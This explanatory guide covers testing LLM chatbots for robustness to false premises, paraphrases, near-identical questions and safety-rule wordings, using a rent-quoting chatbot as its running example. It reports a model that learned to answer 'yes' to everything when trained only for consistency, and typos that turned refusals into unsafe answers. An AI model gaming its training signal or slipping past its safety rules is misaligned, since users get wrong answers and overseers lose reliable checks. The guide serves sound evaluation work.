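A false statement can be harder to handle than a missing one because the request looks complete. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) reports a July 2026 test that added false health claims to prompts and labelled each claim as unsupported. A separate condition replaced medical terms with everyday words. Four small models answered 100 items from each of three datasets: research questions, medical exam questions, and tweets to classify as for, against or neutral on Covid vaccines.

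| Model | Original prompt | With a false claim | In everyday words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |

False claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and everyday words by 1.4. The effect varied greatly between tasks. Qwen lost 19 points on the tweets but gained 2 on the exam questions. All four models correctly classified one tweet as favourable to vaccines, but changed their answer when the prompt included the claim that natural immunity is always better.

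In Zhao and Yang's table, the confidence intervals with and without false claims overlap for every model except Mistral, although they write that the intervals don't overlap. The effect could still be real for the other three models, especially since each model answered the same items in both conditions, but the evidence is weaker than Zhao and Yang suggest. They also didn't test adding a true or harmless sentence, so some of the loss may come from the distraction rather than the falsehood.

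More importantly, the test measures whether a model can ignore a false claim, not whether it can correct a false premise. The models had to choose from fixed answers, so they couldn't tell the user that the claim was wrong. The claims were also added to questions that made sense without them. But when a tenant asks what six months cost at "1,200 euros a year", the answer depends on the false statement. Ignoring it isn't enough, because the tenant may still believe that a year costs 1,200 euros.

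A chatbot can detect this mistake by comparing the figures in the message with the agency's price list. It can't tell when a tenant has typed 9 months instead of 6, so the best defence is to repeat the facts in the answer, which gives the tenant a chance to notice the error: "Nine months at 1,200 euros a month cost 10,800 euros."

The model also has to accept the user's corrections. Chen and colleagues ran a small test of this with a simulated user who stated false values and later corrected them. The Llama 3.1 8B model they trained was about as accurate as when the user had made no mistakes. They call the test preliminary, and it covers only mistakes that the user notices.

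A test of whether a chatbot corrects users' false statements needs matched pairs of requests, one with a true statement and one with a false one. Without the true versions, a chatbot that disputed everything would get full marks. The developer could put the correct monthly rent in half of the messages and a wrong figure in the other half, then count the errors the chatbot misses and the correct figures it disputes.

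## Deciding whether the system is ready for its users

Matched pairs of requests can also help reveal whether a chatbot has become too tolerant. In trying to get the same answer to different wordings, a developer may have taught the chatbot to overlook differences that matter. Before release, the letting agency's developer should test for this, decide how much inconsistency is acceptable, check that the chatbot follows its safety rules when requests are worded in ordinary ways, and watch real tenants use it.

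### Near-identical requests with different answers

Each question in the test set should have a near-twin with a different right answer, like the "six weeks" version of the rent question.

| Request | Near-twin | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which flats allow dogs? | Which flats don't allow dogs? | Two different lists |
| The leaflet says no more than four tablets a day. Can I take four? | The leaflet says no more than four tablets a day. Can I take five? | Yes; no |
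| The deadline for notice is 1 March. Can I give notice on 1 March? | The deadline for notice is 1 March. Can I give notice on 2 March? | Yes; no |

Suppose a developer tests three chatbots on 100 questions, each with two correct wordings and one near-twin. The results below are invented.

| Chatbot | Same answer to both wordings | Right in both wordings | Answer changes for the near-twin | Right answer to the near-twin |
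|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 15% | 10% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| C | 96% | 94% | 95% | 92% |

C is the only one a tenant could rely on. A mostly ignores the changed detail, and B notices it but often gets the new answer wrong. Without the near-twins, A and B look perfect and C looks slightly worse.

The last column matters more than the one before it, because an answer can change by chance. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a paper on medical models that read images, makes this point about its own tests and argues that a change should count only if the new answer is the one the edit implies.

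Some answers also change when a prompt is harmlessly reworded, so the developer needs to measure how often this happens as a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that, across 919 medical exam cases, changing the patient's gender flipped the answer about as often as a harmless rewording did (14.9 and 14.1 percent). Without the rewording figure, the gender figure would have looked like evidence of bias.

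The two test items in each pair should differ only slightly, and the correct answers should be balanced across the test. *FormInv* (2026) tests models on 50 mathematical theorems, most of them true, so a model that called everything true would score well. Its remedy is to pair each theorem with a false version made by a single edit, such as dropping a condition.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B to give matching answers to two phrasings of the same yes/no question about a chest X-ray. When the training rewarded only consistency, the model learned to say "yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they added a term for correct answers, the share of questions whose answer flipped fell from 14.6 to 4.4 percent, while accuracy stayed about the same (84.2 percent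 before training and 82.3 after). To catch a model that always says "yes", a test can pair "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) with "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?", which has the opposite answer.

### How models handle small changes in meaning

Recent models still often miss a negation added to a question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted a negation. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model might still answer "Madrid". The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 percent.

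Few people would ask that question, and a model might reasonably assume the "not" was a mistake, so these rates probably exaggerate how often models miss a "not" in ordinary requests. More worryingly, models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Negation works inside the models by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favoured alternative, and weak suppression can't overcome a strongly supported answer. Near-twins may therefore be most needed for the questions that a chatbot answers most reliably.

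Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models on pairs of cases that differ in one fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, which determines whether a drug warning applies. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both cases correctly in only 48.3 percent of 89 pairs. It answered 69.9 percent of the individual questions correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would get about 49 percent of pairs right (0.699²). The pair score alone therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the changed fact.

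The direction of the errors is better evidence. On average, the models were right 57.7 percent of the time when the patient's details triggered a warning, but only 37.1 percent when the details meant that the warning didn't apply. In most of the wrong answers where it didn't apply, the model mentioned the changed fact but kept the warning anyway. For example, one rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol when a measure of kidney function is below 30, and the patient's was 52. The medical model Lingshu-32B correctly concluded that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but then chose tramadol. A developer who reads only the model's explanation could easily miss this kind of error.

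In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six models on 50 well-known programming problems. When the researchers swapped a crucial word, such as "max" for "min", only 54 percent of the resulting programs stopped passing the tests for the original problem. Some of those programs may have been faulty, so the share that solved the new problem is probably lower. The models also usually solved the original problem after the researchers deleted most of its description, provided the function's name remained. They seem to have recognised the problem and written its usual solution. Ismailov and Asanova call for tests and training that reward models for ignoring harmless noise and responding to changes in meaning.

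### Robustness and control in a business task

Ma (馬, 2026), in *LLMの頑健性と可制御性* ("The robustness and controllability of LLMs"), argues that businesses should worry less about robustness and more about controllability. Ma defines robustness as giving equivalent outputs for equivalent prompts, and controllability as changing the output to match a change in the prompt's meaning.

Ma tested prompts for sorting travel customers' enquiries into several hundred categories, which the prompt listed with descriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 90.4 percent of the time with the original prompt. Its accuracy stayed between 90.0 and 90.7 percent when Ma turned the prompt into bullet points, removed the line breaks, or translated it into Japanese or Chinese. Light noise also made little difference. But accuracy fell sharply when Ma removed even a tenth of the category entries or swapped their descriptions.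 GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. Ma concludes that preparing plenty of accurate information improves results faster than refining the prompt's wording.

The advice is sensible, but the experiment makes the contrast look larger than it is. If the prompt no longer lists the category a customer needs, the model can hardly choose it, so some of the drop was inevitable. The drop after swapping descriptions is a good sign, because it suggests the models were using the information they were given. The study also covers only one task, and a model wrote the enquiries from the same category descriptions, which probably made them easier to sort than real customers' messages.

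The letting agency's developer can run a similar test on the price list by temporarily changing a flat's monthly rent from 1,200 to 1,250 euros. The chatbot's total for six months should then rise from 7,200 to 7,500 euros. If it still quotes 7,200, it is getting the figure from somewhere other than the price list, perhaps from an old example in the application prompt.

### How much stability to demand

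People also change their answers when the instructions change, so perfect stability isn't always a fair standard. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion it describes. Ten people answered each item under each instruction, and nobody saw more than one version of the instructions for either task. Each model answered 100 times.

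The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each change moved the distribution of answers, where 0 means no change. The table shows some results for offensiveness, with averages calculated from the models' individual scores.

| Change to the instructions | Five models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction in the list of labels | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Typing errors in the labels | 0.23 | 0.29 |
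| Labels in reverse order | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Finer or coarser set of labels | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The people's figures are high even for a trivial change, probably because ten answers give a much noisier distribution than a hundred, so about 0.3 is roughly their baseline. Reversing the labels barely raised that figure, while the models' average rose from 0.06 to 0.27. New labels shifted the answers of both groups. In the emotion task, replacing the labels with synonyms gave a distance of 0.42 for the models and 0.44 for people, though some shift is unavoidable when the permitted answers change.

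People were steadier than the models, but reversing the labels still shifted their offensiveness ratings by a statistically significant amount, as did one set of typing errors in the emotion labels.

For specialised tasks, comparing the system with experts is a stricter test. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five models what care patients needed, after changing the tone of the patients' messages or their gender. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7 percent against 90.5), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone became more colourful.

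Such a rewrite might change the medical facts too, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average across the changes and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians were stable partly because of how the researchers selected the cases. The models' losses are still informative, because they occurred where most physicians saw no reason to change the advice. All five models are now well behind the best available.

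The letting agency's developer can make a small comparison of this kind by asking a few colleagues to answer reworded messages. The colleagues should all say 7,200 euros however the tenant phrases the question, so any other total from the chatbot is a fault. They may well disagree about how urgent a repair is, and the chatbot's answers could reasonably vary about as much as theirs.

The developer should set the acceptable failure rate before seeing the results. Even if the system passes all 200 independent test questions, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, because a system with that rate would pass all 200 about 5 percent of the time (0.985²⁰⁰).

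### Safety rules in ordinary wordings

Developers often test safety rules against deliberate attacks, but ordinary changes in wording can also affect whether a model follows them. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) added typing errors and paraphrases to harmful requests and found that these small changes could turn a refusal into an unsafe answer, or the reverse, in several open models.

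Tests of a model's character may have the same weakness. In a small exploratory test in 2026, rewording the prompts had inconsistent effects on 14 models' scores on evaluations of honesty, persuasion and flattery. Rewording changed the flattery scores more than repeating the same prompt did, but the evidence for honesty and persuasion was weaker. More capable models weren't clearly more consistent. The test used only two or three base prompts for each evaluation, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it is a good reason not to trust a safety score based on one wording.

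The letting agency's most important safety rule might be that the chatbot never reveals one tenant's details to another. The test set should include requests that the chatbot must refuse under this rule and similar requests that it can answer, such as a tenant asking when their own lease ends. Each request should appear in several ordinary wordings, some with typing errors, and the developer should run each version several times.

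The developer should count leaks and needless refusals separately and compare results request by request, because new leaks and prevented ones can cancel out in the total. Giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in tenant's records is safer still, because this protection doesn't depend on how anyone words a request.

### What simulated users can replace

Simulated tenants can complete hundreds of conversations overnight, but in the Oxford medical trial simulated users did much better than real ones. In 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between the two as scarce, though there is now more evidence.

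In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to the same customer service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent of the time.

The simulators were easier to serve than people because they gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. The simulators also rated the agent more favorably. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again.

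Using a more capable model didn't reliably make the simulation more realistic, and neither did using four models trained to imitate users or people. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features of its messages became more human-like, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that a simulated user can seem human to a judge even when its vocabulary differs from real users' vocabulary.

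*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap in behavior between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Its first step towards reducing the gap is to combine pairs of simulators with complementary behaviors.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing versions of a chatbot and for finding faults that would affect anyone, such as forgetting the length of stay halfway through a conversation. They can't show how often tenants will leave out the length of stay, or whether they will understand the reply. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

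### Testing with real tenants

Test participants should resemble the people who will use the product. For the letting agency, that means including tenants who type on phones, write in a second language or a dialect, or have never rented before. Zhou and colleagues' participants were mostly English speakers in the United States playing a role, so even the results from human participants may not apply to other users.

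The number of participants needed depends on what the developer wants to learn. If a problem affects one tenant in ten, a test with five people will miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and one with thirty will miss it 4 percent of the time. Estimating a success rate takes more people. If 80 out of 100 tenants succeed, the true rate is probably between 72 and 88 percent. The same arithmetic applies within each group, so a developer can learn very little about second-language speakers in general from three of them in a test of thirty.

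The main outcome should be what the tenant knows or does after using the chatbot, because a tenant can misread a correct total on the screen. The developer could ask each tenant to write down the total they expect to pay, then compare it with the correct figure. The developer could also record how often the first message lacked a necessary fact, whether the chatbot asked for it, and how confident tenants were when they were wrong.

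Neither automatic marking nor customers' opinions can replace this outcome. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people judged 70.6 percent of the conversations marked automatically as failures to be successful, and a third of those marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers attribute this disagreement to weaknesses in the marking, which probably explain some of it. But customers can't see the company's database, so they may also think that a booking has gone through when it hasn't.

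The test also needs a comparison group, such as tenants who use the agency's price page or email staff. If 85 percent of tenants get the right total from the chatbot and 95 percent get it from the price page, the chatbot isn't ready to replace the page. Once the results are good enough, the agency can offer the chatbot to a small share of tenants first, while staff check the totals.

### Release checklist

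The letting agency's chatbot is ready when the developer can confirm each of these points:

1. The pass marks date from before the final tests.
2. The tests used the finished chatbot, with its real price list and settings, and wordings that played no part in building it.
3. The chatbot meets the pass mark for accuracy in its least favourable wording as well as on average.
4. Near-twins get their own correct answers, and a new price in the price list changes the total.
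5. The chatbot asks for the length of stay when it is missing and doesn't ask when the tenant has already given it.
6. In every ordinary wording tested, the chatbot refuses forbidden requests and answers permitted ones.
7. Real tenants get the right total at least as often as with the agency's existing service, including tenants whose writing is least conventional.
8. A named person will read a sample of conversations after release and repeat the tests whenever the model, application prompt or price list changes.
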